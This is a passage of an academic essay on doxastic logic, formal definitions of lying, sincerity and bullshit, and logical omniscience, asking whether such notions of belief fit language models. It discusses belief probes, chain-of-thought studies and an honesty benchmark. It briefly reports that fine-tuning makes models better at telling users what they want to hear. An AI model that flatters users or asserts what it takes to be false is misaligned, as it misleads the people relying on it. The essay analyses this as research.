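# Logical Omniscience, Explicit Belief and the Application of Doxastic Logic to Neural Networks

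## Belief in modal logic and in language models: the background

Doxastic logic is the modal logic of belief. A modal logic extends ordinary logic with an operator such as "necessarily" or "it is known that". In doxastic logic the operator is B, and Bφ means that an agent believes φ, where φ can be any sentence of the formal language. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use logics of this kind to reason about what people or programs take to be true. Some have used them to define lying, roughly, as asserting something while believing it false.

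A definition like that assumes there is a fact about what the speaker believes. A logician's model always includes such a fact, because it specifies whether the speaker believes each sentence of the language. A neural network trained to produce text comes with no such specification. It has weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and outputs, and it isn't obvious which of these, if any, would be a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from the same uncertainty about whether notions like belief usefully describe such systems. Applying the logical definition of lying to a network therefore requires some understanding of what the logic means by belief and what in the network could fit that meaning.

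### Possible worlds

The standard reading of Bφ comes from Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained belief in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the idea with the example of Zoe, who is wondering whether there is a hen or a dog in the yard. If she has no information about either animal, she must consider four scenarios: a hen and a dog, only a hen, only a dog, or neither. A possible world is a scenario detailed enough to settle whether each basic sentence under discussion is true. Zoe believes that there is a hen when she has ruled out, rightly or wrongly, every scenario without one.

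A formal model consists of a set of worlds, a valuation that lists the worlds at which each basic sentence is true, and an accessibility relation R between worlds. Writing wRv means that v is compatible with what the agent believes at w. If w were the actual world, the agent's beliefs would leave v standing as a candidate for how things are. The clause for belief is then:

Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

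An agent disbelieves φ when she believes its negation (B¬φ). She leaves φ open when she believes neither φ nor its negation, which happens when φ is true at some accessible worlds and false at others.

The clause doesn't require w to be accessible from itself, so an agent can have false beliefs at w. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi's textbook on reasoning about knowledge, gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does take them, the actual world is not among the worlds Fred considers possible, and he falsely believes that his son doesn't take drugs.

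### The axioms

The standard logic of belief is called KD45, after its four axioms. In the table, ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ⊥ stands for any contradiction, such as "p and not p".

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | Accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent who believes "if φ then ψ" and believes φ also believes ψ | Any relation at all |
| D | ¬B⊥ | The agent never believes a contradiction | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
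| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | An agent who believes φ believes that she believes it | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | An agent who doesn't believe φ believes that she doesn't | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

The logic also has a rule called necessitation, which lets us infer Bφ from a proof of φ, so the agent believes every theorem. The rule applies only to theorems. If it also applied to sentences that merely happen to be true, the agent would believe every truth.

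The sentence "if p and q, then p" is a truth of propositional logic, so the agent believes it by necessitation. Axiom K then gives B(p and q) → Bp, so an agent who believes that there is a hen and a dog also believes that there is a hen. Longer proofs of the same kind show that an agent who believes some premises also believes everything that follows from them.

K and necessitation hold for any accessibility relation, so anyone who accepts the possible-worlds clause must accept them too. K holds because, when "if φ then ψ" and φ are both true at every accessible world, so is ψ. Necessitation holds because a logical truth is true at every world, and therefore at every accessible one.

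Each of the remaining axioms depends on a property of R. Axiom D requires R to be serial, meaning that every world has at least one world accessible from it. If no world were accessible from w, every φ would be trivially true at all accessible worlds, and the agent would believe everything at w, contradictions included. Axiom 4 holds when R is transitive, meaning that the agent can reach in one step every world she can reach in two. If she believes φ at w, φ is true at every world she can reach in one step, and therefore at every world she can reach in two, so she believes that she believes φ. Axiom 5 holds when R is Euclidean, meaning that any two worlds accessible from w are accessible from each other. If she doesn't believe φ at w, φ is false at some accessible world u. Because u is accessible from every world accessible from w, she doesn't believe φ at any of those worlds, so at w she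 believes that she doesn't believe it. *Completeness and Complexity* proves that the theorems of KD45 are exactly the formulas that are true throughout every model whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean.

KD45 omits T, the axiom that whatever the agent believes is true. Logicians accept T for knowledge and reject it for belief, and many treat this as the difference between the two. The introspection axioms, 4 and 5, are more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka accepted axiom 4 for belief and Wolfgang Lenzen raised objections to it, while axiom 5 is controversial because it assumes that the agent has a complete overview of her own mind. This assumption suits the hyper-rational players of game theory better than it suits people. Fagin and his co-authors hold that, at least for knowledge, the right choice of axioms depends on the application.

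### A model with three worlds

With a single agent, every KD45 model reduces to one real world and a set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The same set is accessible from every world, and it may or may not contain the real one.

Here is a variation on Zoe's case. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard". The hen has escaped and a dog has got in. Zoe can't see the yard, but she hears clucking from next door and takes it to be her own hen. The dog never barks, so she has no idea whether one is there. The model needs three worlds:

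- w1, the real world: no hen, a dog
- w2: a hen and a dog
- w3: a hen, no dog

Only w2 and w3 are accessible from each of the three worlds, so Zoe believes a sentence at w1 exactly when it is true at both w2 and w3.

| Sentence | At w2 | At w3 | Zoe's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a hen (p) | true | true | believes it, wrongly |
| There is no hen (¬p) | false | false | disbelieves it, wrongly |
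| There is a dog (q) | true | false | leaves it open |
| There is a hen or a dog | true | true | believes it |
| There is a hen and a dog | true | false | leaves it open |
| There is a dog and no hen | false | false | disbelieves it, though it is exactly the case |
| Zoe believes there is a hen (Bp) | true | true | believes it |
| Zoe believes there is a dog (Bq) | false | false | disbelieves it |

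The last two rows illustrate axioms 4 and 5. Leaving aside sentences about Zoe's own beliefs, p and q combine into sixteen statements that differ in meaning. She believes four of them, disbelieves four and leaves eight open. These counts are exact because the model contains no other facts about her mind. She also believes that each of her beliefs is correct, since everything she believes is true at w2 and w3. She is mistaken only at w1. If she told a visitor there that no hen was in the yard, she would be saying something true that she believes to be false.

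In the model, Zoe believes every consequence of her beliefs, however remote, including "there is a hen or a dog", a sentence she may never have considered. This is the problem of logical omniscience. To address this problem, Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated explicit beliefs, which the agent holds in a form she can use, from implicit beliefs, which are whatever follows from the explicit ones.

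### What a language model computes

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "so long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, giving 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to the rest. To produce sentences, a program repeatedly draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

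The text a user supplies is the prompt. Prompting a model with a question works because answers are likely continuations of questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability. An answer is therefore a draw from a probability distribution, and the same model can answer the same question differently on different draws. Nothing in Zoe's model corresponds to this sampling.

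Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, an operation called attention, and then puts each token's vector through a small neural network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. By the last layer, the vector for "in" has to contain everything relevant to the next token, because the model computes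 the final probabilities from that vector alone.

The activations are the vectors computed between input and output. They are different for every prompt and do not persist after the computation ends. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model is given the beginnings of passages from a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, for instance towards answers that human raters prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is a reason not to infer a model's beliefs directly from its answers.

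### One pass and many

In a forward pass, a language model processes the text once through all its layers and produces one next token. The number of layers is fixed, so a model with 40 layers puts information through at most 40 rounds of processing per pass, whether the prompt is a line or a book. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that the only way to get more rounds is to produce a token and feed it back in, so a model that writes a thousand tokens before its answer gets a thousand passes one after another. Current "reasoning" models routinely write such text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer.

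Researchers disagree about how much the chain contributes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, treats the written tokens as an external memory but also suggests that their meaning may matter less than the extra computation they allow, since models sometimes do well with placeholders instead. A study by He and colleagues tested this on problems that can't be solved in a fixed number of rounds. They trained small transformers to multiply out long sequences of elements of a mathematical group, a task much like tracking where a set of objects ends up after many shuffles. With the chain, the models solved sequences of every length tested. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, and replacing it with filler did no better. On two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy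 of larger open models by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shuffling its tokens lowered it as much. So for problems with many dependent steps, models need the content of the chain, not only the extra computation. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds theoretical support by showing that even a small increase in the number of written steps strictly enlarges the class of problems that transformers can solve.

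When a conclusion lies many steps away from the information in a language model's weights, the model can be unable to reach it in a single pass but reach it easily after writing out a page of reasoning. Whether the model counts as explicitly believing the conclusion may therefore depend on whether it is allowed to write out the intermediate steps.

### Probes

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan, for example, has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track which sentences are true because that helps it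 predict text. The reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein are themselves open to the conclusion that models have none.

They propose looking for beliefs in a model's internal activations. An economist can offer a person a bet and infer her degree of belief from her choice, but it is unclear whether a language model would care about winning. However, anyone with a copy of a model can read all of its activations, which nobody can do with the neurons in a person's brain. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

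*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical recipe. Researchers feed the model statements whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the vector a at the final token in one chosen layer. They subtract the average vector μ. Then they fit a vector d, of the same length as a, so that

σ(d · (a − μ))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The method is ordinary logistic regression. The researchers fit d on 70 percent of the statements and test it on the other 30 percent.

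The vector d is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a statement as true or false depending on which side of the average its activations lie along d. A high score on the test statements means that the activations differ systematically between true and false statements, but it doesn't establish what the difference is. With sentences about cities and countries, the probe could be detecting how often the two names occur together in print, which usually, but not always, matches whether the sentence is true.

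## What the logical definition of lying requires of a speaker's beliefs

On the most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false and intends him to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie. Suppose Zoe wrongly believes that her hen is in the yard, and tries to put off a neighbour who wants to buy it by telling him that there is no hen there. She has lied, although what she said is true. One of the entry's examples is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about his comrade Gris. Ibbieta says that Gris is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes that Gris is with his cousins. By chance Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Some philosophers hold that a lie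 must also be false, and on their view neither Zoe nor Ibbieta lied.

### The definition in BIC

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, turned this definition into a formula. The name of their logic, BIC, stands for belief, intention and communication, and it has an operator for each. With one speaker and one hearer, four pieces of notation are enough:

- Bσ: the speaker believes σ
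- Cσ: the speaker communicates σ to the hearer
- Iσ: the speaker intends σ to be the case
- Bₕσ: the hearer believes σ

Writing ∧ for "and", the definition of lying is:

LIE(σ) = Cσ ∧ B¬σ ∧ IBₕσ

Under the logical definition, a speaker lies if they communicate σ, believe that σ is false, and intend the hearer to believe σ. Related definitions differ mainly in what they require the speaker to believe.

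| Speech act | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | Cσ ∧ Bσ | Zoe says that there is a hen in the yard |
| Intentional sincere communication | Cσ ∧ Bσ ∧ IBₕσ | She says so and wants the neighbour to believe it |
| Bullshit | Cσ ∧ ¬Bσ ∧ ¬B¬σ | She says that there is a dog in the yard, with no idea whether there is |
| Intentional bullshit | Cσ ∧ ¬Bσ ∧ ¬B¬σ ∧ IBₕσ | She says so because she wants the neighbour to stay out |

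Sakama and his co-authors add a second kind of lie to cover cases like the following. A crime boss has spotted an undercover agent in his organisation and tells the agent that there are no informants. He can't hope that the agent will believe this, but he can hope the agent will believe that the boss believes it. The formula for such lies replaces IBₕσ with IBₕBσ and keeps B¬σ as the condition on the speaker's own belief.

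In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) compared several formulas for lying and judged the 2010 version of this one to be the first that met all the conditions philosophers commonly set. Two earlier formulas, by O'Neill and Caminada, both contained B¬σ, but O'Neill's had no intention to make the hearer believe σ itself, and Caminada's had neither a hearer nor an intention.

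So the definition requires a single belief of the speaker. The formula doesn't require her other beliefs to be consistent, or require her to draw conclusions from them or know what they are. Those properties come from the axioms of BIC. Belief obeys KD45, and necessitation applies to all three operators. Intention and communication each obey K and D, so a speaker intends whatever follows from what she intends, communicates whatever follows from what she communicates, and never intends or communicates a contradiction. Bridging axioms connect the operators, for example Cσ → BCσ (a speaker who communicates σ believes that she does) and Iσ → BIσ (a speaker who intends σ believes that she does). One could therefore keep the formula for lying and replace B with a weaker notion of belief.

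Even the one belief the formula requires may depend partly on the axioms. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins. If he has never considered the sentence "Gris is not in the cemetery", he believes it only because it follows from where he thinks Gris is and the fact that nobody is in two places at once.

### Believing false and not believing true

Zoe has no belief about whether there is a dog. If she says there is one, she neither believes her statement (¬Bσ) nor believes it to be false (¬B¬σ). Sakama and colleagues call this "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without concern for their truth. Their example is a financial consultant who charges by the hour and recommends buying stocks, with no view on whether that is wise and no interest in whether the client believes it. A salesperson on commission who praises a product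 he knows nothing about does want the customer to believe him, so his praise is intentional bullshit.

Some philosophers would say that these speakers are lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Carson's view that it is enough for lying that the speaker doesn't believe the statement or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people lie when they make unqualified assertions about a matter on which they have no view. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count a speaker as a liar if she believes that her assertion is false or believes that it is not true. A beggar who has no children, says that all his children need medical attention, and considers the sentence neither true nor false meets only the second condition. Heidenreich reads Chisholm and Feehan as including speakers with no belief either way, but their condition as worded requires the speaker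 to believe that the statement isn't true. In BIC, where every sentence is true or false, believing that a sentence isn't true is the same as believing that it is false.

Under axiom D, an agent who believes ¬σ doesn't believe σ, so anyone who says something she believes is false also says something she doesn't believe is true. The converse fails, as in the example of Zoe's dog. Churn-Jung Liau, whose work on trust Sakama and colleagues discuss, calls an agent who says ψ and believes ¬ψ an intentional liar, and one who says ψ without believing it an irresponsible liar. Liau defines an honest agent as one who is never an irresponsible liar, and infers that honest agents are never intentional liars. This inference also needs D, because without it an agent could say ψ while believing both ψ and ¬ψ.

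Hans van Ditmarsch (2011) drew the same three-way distinction in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. An announcement of p is truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if she believes ¬p, and a bluff if she believes neither. He considered defining a bluff by ¬Bp alone but noticed that every lie would then be a bluff. He leaves out intention, so the kind of announcement depends only on what the speaker believes. *On the Logic of Lying*, a companion paper by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, often leaves out the speaker too. It treats her as an outside observer who sees everything correctly, so "the speaker believes that p is false" becomes "p is false". This simplification is sensible for studying how lies change hearers' beliefs, but it would count every honest error as a lie if applied to a speaker who can be wrong.

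Some current systems don't distinguish between believing a statement is false and not believing it is true. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, wrote a program that classifies Ibbieta's statements and judges them by several moral theories. It stores a speaker's beliefs as a list and treats anything missing from the list as false. Ibbieta's list places his comrade with family and not in the cemetery, so the program correctly classifies his statement about the cemetery as a lie. But if a prisoner with no idea where the comrade was made the same statement, his list wouldn't include the cemetery either, and the program would also classify his statement as a lie. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent someone who believes neither σ nor ¬σ, and so can't express bullshit.

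### What each axiom contributes

Sakama and colleagues prove a series of results about lying, sincerity and bullshit, and their proofs show where the axioms do some work.

No lie is sincere, because a sincere lie would require the speaker to believe both σ and ¬σ, which D excludes. In the form ¬B⊥, D forbids only belief in a contradiction, so the proof also needs a limited form of closure that combines the speaker's two beliefs into a belief in "σ and ¬σ". Someone who never combined them could hold both and still satisfy ¬B⊥.

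Joining a lie to a sincere statement makes the combined statement a lie. Suppose a job applicant can type but can't do technical writing, and claims she can do both. Let λ be "I can do technical writing" and σ be "I can type". She believes ¬λ. The sentence "if not λ, then not both λ and σ" is a logical truth, so by necessitation she believes it, and by K she believes that λ and σ are not both true. So she believes her combined claim is false. This argument uses only one easy step of closure and doesn't depend on σ being sincere, so joining a lie to intentional bullshit also produces a lie. If she didn't take that step, she would have no belief about the combined claim, and the formula wouldn't apply to it. She would still be lying about technical writing, because communicating that she has both skills includes communicating that she has each.

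For the intention clause, the proof also assumes that the hearer combines his beliefs and that the speaker's intentions take this into account. It needs these assumptions to get from "she intends him to believe λ" and "she intends him to believe σ" to "she intends him to believe both". In BIC, every agent reasons perfectly and believes that all the others do too.

Bullshit is different, because two bullshit statements can combine to make a lie. A gossip who knows that only one person can win a prize, but has no idea who did, might tell a friend that Ann won it and also that Bea won it. Each statement is bullshit on its own, but she believes their conjunction is false, so she has lied if she intends her friend to believe that conjunction.

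The logical definition implies that liars believe they are lying, provided that introspection holds for each part of the definition. By axiom 4, B¬σ implies BB¬σ, and the bridging axioms allow the same step for the communication and the intention. Without axiom 4, a man could tell his friends that his marriage is happy, believe that it isn't, and not believe that he believes this. He would then be lying by the definition without being aware of it. The corresponding result for bullshit relies on axiom 5, because a bullshitter has to notice that he lacks certain beliefs. It seems fairly realistic to keep axiom 4 but reject axiom 5, so that liars always recognise their lies but bullshitters may not recognise their bullshit.

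The table lists other results from the same paper.

| Result | What the proof uses | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asserts a contradiction, sincerely or as a lie | D for communication | A speaker could assert one |
| Nobody lies about a logical truth | D for belief | A speaker who believed a contradiction could do so |
| Nobody lies that σ and also lies that ¬σ | D for communication | Nothing new: D for belief also excludes it, since she would have to believe both ¬σ and σ |
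| Nobody sincerely says "σ, but I don't believe σ" | D and axiom 4 | A speaker could believe σ and believe that she doesn't |
| Nobody lies that σ and also lies that she doesn't believe σ | D and axiom 5, though axiom 4 would do instead | Without both 4 and 5, a speaker could believe ¬σ and wrongly think that she believes σ |
| Nobody bullshits about her own beliefs | Axioms 4 and 5 | Without 5, a speaker could have no view on whether she believes σ |
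| Nobody bullshits about a logical truth | Necessitation | A speaker could assert one without any view on it |
| Nobody lies to herself, provided she never intends to lose a belief she has | D, for the beliefs she intends to have | She could intend to believe σ and to go on believing ¬σ |

### A speaker with contradictory beliefs

Sakama and colleagues also prove that intentional communication is always intentional sincere communication, a lie or intentional bullshit. Their proof cites D, but propositional logic is enough. For any σ, the speaker believes σ, believes ¬σ or believes neither, whatever B means, so at least one of the three labels always applies. Bullshit can't overlap with the other two, since it requires the absence of the beliefs they require. D is needed only to rule out communication that is both sincere and a lie because the speaker believes both σ and ¬σ.

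| Believes σ | Believes ¬σ | Intentional communication of σ is |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | sincere |
| no | yes | a lie |
| no | no | bullshit |
| yes | yes | sincere and a lie (D excludes this row) |

Suppose Nora believes that her brother has repaid his loan, because she saw the transfer in the bank's app. She also believes that he hasn't, because he told her so last week and she has never connected the two. She tells her sister that he has repaid it (σ), and wants her sister to believe this. Because Nora believes both σ and ¬σ, she satisfies the definitions of both intentional sincere communication and lying. It is also unclear whether she is lying in the ordinary sense of the word.

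Removing D from BIC to admit Nora would not help much. Closure would combine her two beliefs into a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, she would believe everything. Anything she then said with the intention of being believed would be both sincere and a lie, and she could never bullshit.

An agent can come to believe everything by accepting new information. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe an agent who obeys KD45, wrongly believes p, and then learns that p is false. In their logic, he accepts this without giving up his old belief, so no world remains accessible to him and he believes every statement. Anything he then says meets the conditions for both a truthful announcement and a lying one. Van Ditmarsch therefore also develops logics in which hearers reject statements that conflict with their beliefs, or revise their beliefs to accommodate them. *The MASK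 Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models for honesty, uses a simpler remedy. It does not count a model as having lied when its answers fail to express a consistent belief, which in effect makes D, the consistency axiom, a precondition for lying.

### An honest mistake in logic

KD45 can represent honest mistakes about facts. In van Ditmarsch's example, Anne and Bill each hear a whispered number and know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill then lies that he knows hers. If he had 1, he would know hers was 2, because Anne would have known his number if hers were 0. So Anne concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She is wrong, but she believes what she says. In the model, the real situation isn't among the worlds she considers possible.

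A speaker can also make a mistake in logic. Maya, a map designer, tells her editor in good faith that on their new map Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg are each red, green or blue, and that no two neighbours have the same colour. These four countries all border one another, so they need four colours. We can write Maya's statement in propositional logic as a formula σ, using twelve basic sentences such as "Belgium is red" and stating for each pair of neighbours that they don't share a colour. No assignment of truth and falsity to the twelve sentences makes σ true, so σ is a contradiction.

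Maya believes σ, says it, and wants her editor to believe it. No model of BIC satisfies this description. Since ¬σ is a theorem, necessitation gives B¬σ, so Maya believes that her own statement is false. Axiom D then implies that she doesn't believe σ, so she can't be sincere, and D for communication implies that she can't have said it.

Allowing people to utter contradictions would not solve the problem, because she would then be saying something that, according to the logic, she believes to be false. On a definition without an intention clause, like Caminada's earlier one, that makes her a liar. On the full definition, she would also be a liar if we allowed her to intend that her editor believe a contradiction, which she does intend without realising it.

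The opposite error, in which a lie counts as sincere, also occurs. Suppose Maya still thinks that her three-colour map works but wants the budget for a fourth ink. She tells the editor that if all four countries are red, green or blue, then two neighbours have the same colour. She thinks this is false and says it to deceive him. Like Ibbieta, she has accidentally told the truth, and by the traditional definition she has lied. But her statement is equivalent to ¬σ, which is a theorem, so in BIC she believes it and is sincere. By necessitation for communication, everyone in BIC sincerely communicates every logical truth to everyone else at all times, even when silent.

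The problem arises for ordinary statements too, not only for logically false or logically true ones like Maya's. Tom believes that the pharmacy closes at noon on Saturdays and that it is Saturday afternoon. He hasn't connected these beliefs, and when a neighbour asks about the pharmacy, he says it's open. BIC doesn't rule this out, because "the pharmacy is open" is not a contradiction. But by closure, he also believes that the pharmacy is closed, and he wants the neighbour to believe that it's open, so he satisfies all three clauses of the definition of lying. One could reply that Tom must have forgotten for a moment what day it was, in which case he lacked one of the premises and didn't lie. That may be right, but the reply has to hold for every failure to draw a conclusion, including failures where the person would readily confirm each premise if asked.

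After presenting the axioms, Sakama and colleagues remark that their agents believe every theorem. They describe this logical omniscience as a fundamental difficulty of possible-worlds semantics and say they won't address it further. They acknowledge that one could make a similar complaint about communication, since a speaker in BIC communicates everything her words entail. Their conclusion lists omniscience as an important limitation and leaves a more expressive logic to future work. This was reasonable for their purposes. Their examples include job applicants, salespeople and a man who hides his employer's near-bankruptcy from the girlfriend he wants to marry, and each of these speakers has plainly thought about the sentence that matters.

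## Logical omniscience and why real reasoners lack it

Maya and Tom count as liars in BIC because its agents are logically omniscient: they believe every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people are not logically omniscient. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, uses an example from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got the question wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan.

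The right answer, 5 cents, follows from the two premises by easy arithmetic. If the students' beliefs had been closed under consequence, all of them would have believed that answer, and anyone who said "10 cents" intending to be believed would have been lying.

### How omniscience follows from the clause for belief

A logical truth is true at every world, including all those an agent considers possible, so she believes it. She also believes every consequence of her beliefs. If she believes some premises, they are all true at every world she considers possible. Any consequence of those premises is then true at all those worlds too, so she believes it. The length of the proof makes no difference, because belief here depends only on what is true at the worlds she considers possible.

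### Five forms of omniscience

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that "logical omniscience" covers a class of closure conditions, and a person can fail one of them while meeting another. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, collect counterexamples to many such conditions for knowledge. The first three cases below adapt theirs to belief. The one about King William III of England comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, use a version of it against closure under equivalence. The last case is a well-known puzzle about prefaces.

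| Form | Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | If φ is a logical truth, then Bφ | William III had no belief that England either could or couldn't avoid a nuclear war with France, since he had no concept of nuclear war |
| Believed implication | B(φ → ψ) and Bφ give Bψ | Jones believes that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and that Boston lies further north, but it hasn't struck him that Mary must travel north to visit Fred |
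| Logical implication | If ψ follows from φ, then Bφ gives Bψ | A host believes that 113 guests came, but not that the number of guests is prime (counting arithmetic as part of logic) |
| Equivalence | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then Bφ gives Bψ | William believed that England could avoid war with France, but not that it could avoid war and either could or couldn't avoid a nuclear one |
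| Conjunction | Bφ and Bψ give B(φ ∧ ψ) | An author believes each statement in her book, but expects the book to contain an error somewhere |

An agent who meets the first two conditions meets all five. If she believes φ and ψ follows from φ, then "if φ then ψ" is a logical truth, so she believes that too, and by closure under believed implication she believes ψ. Closure under logical equivalence is a special case of this. For conjunction, if she believes φ and believes ψ, she also believes the logical truth "if φ, then if ψ, then φ and ψ", so two applications of closure under believed implication show that she believes "φ and ψ".

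It is hard to accept closure under equivalence without also accepting closure under logical implication, even though equivalence looks like the least demanding of the five. Suppose that belief is closed under equivalence, and that anyone who believes a conjunction believes both halves. Whenever ψ follows from φ, φ is equivalent to "φ and ψ". Someone who believes φ therefore believes "φ and ψ", and so believes ψ. William's belief that England could avoid war would then give him a belief about nuclear war.

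We therefore have to give up either equivalence or the step from a conjunction to its halves. Hawke and colleagues give up equivalence. In their view, nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late, however bad they are at reasoning, because his being late is part of what they know. This seems right, despite a famous experiment in which subjects read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Of these subjects, 89 percent rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". If believing something just meant giving it a high enough probability, some of them might have believed the conjunction without believing that Linda is a bank teller. But they were ranking probabilities, and it's hard to imagine any of them saying that Linda is a feminist bank teller but might not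 be a bank teller.

### What no program can compute

A student who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong could have got it right, but other failures of closure are unavoidable for any reasoner that works by computation.

In propositional logic, any logical truth can be identified by checking that it is true under every assignment of truth and falsity to its basic sentences. Maya's map statement has twelve basic sentences and therefore 4,096 assignments. A statement with a hundred basic sentences has about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but checking validity (whether a formula is a logical truth) is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is as hard as any problem where a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is an assignment that makes the formula false. A method that is fast on all formulas, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with their length, exists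 if and only if P = NP.

That question is still open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that AI systems had not settled it despite their many other results. Researchers used to have a stronger assumption available, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which solving 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. (3-SAT asks whether some assignment makes a formula of a certain simple shape true, and n is the number of variables.) OpenAI's models refuted this in October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is dominated by a factor of

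2^O(n log log n / √log n),

which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c but is still far from polynomial. He expects it never to beat the standard solvers in practice. So nobody can currently prove that omniscience about propositional logic is out of reach for a fast program.

For richer logics, the argument needs no unproved assumption. First-order logic adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A related result about arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose a network always answers "yes" or "no" when asked about a sentence of arithmetic, and that its beliefs are the sentences it answers "yes" to. (If it samples its answers, the more probable one counts.) Suppose also that these beliefs include a few basic axioms for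 addition and multiplication and don't contradict each other. If they were also closed under consequence, running the network would decide which sentences belong to a consistent, closed theory containing those axioms. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can do this. A network is a program, so its beliefs must leave out some of their consequences or contradict each other, whatever its size and training.

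The network can avoid this only by sometimes not answering. A program can list all the consequences of a set of axioms by going through every possible proof, so it will eventually reach any given consequence. But if a sentence doesn't follow from the axioms, someone who asks about it could wait forever without finding this out.

Parikh objects that complexity is the wrong explanation for most of what people don't know. These results concern infinite families of questions, and any single question has a trivially fast solution. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was open when he wrote. If it is true, there is a sound formal system that has it as an axiom and so proves it in one line. If it is false, a calculation with one even number shows this. The objection is a good one, because an accusation of lying is about one sentence,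 and the theorems establish that every reasoner has gaps but not where they are. To explain why a particular speaker missed a particular conclusion, we have to look at how much reasoning that speaker did.

### One pass and written reasoning

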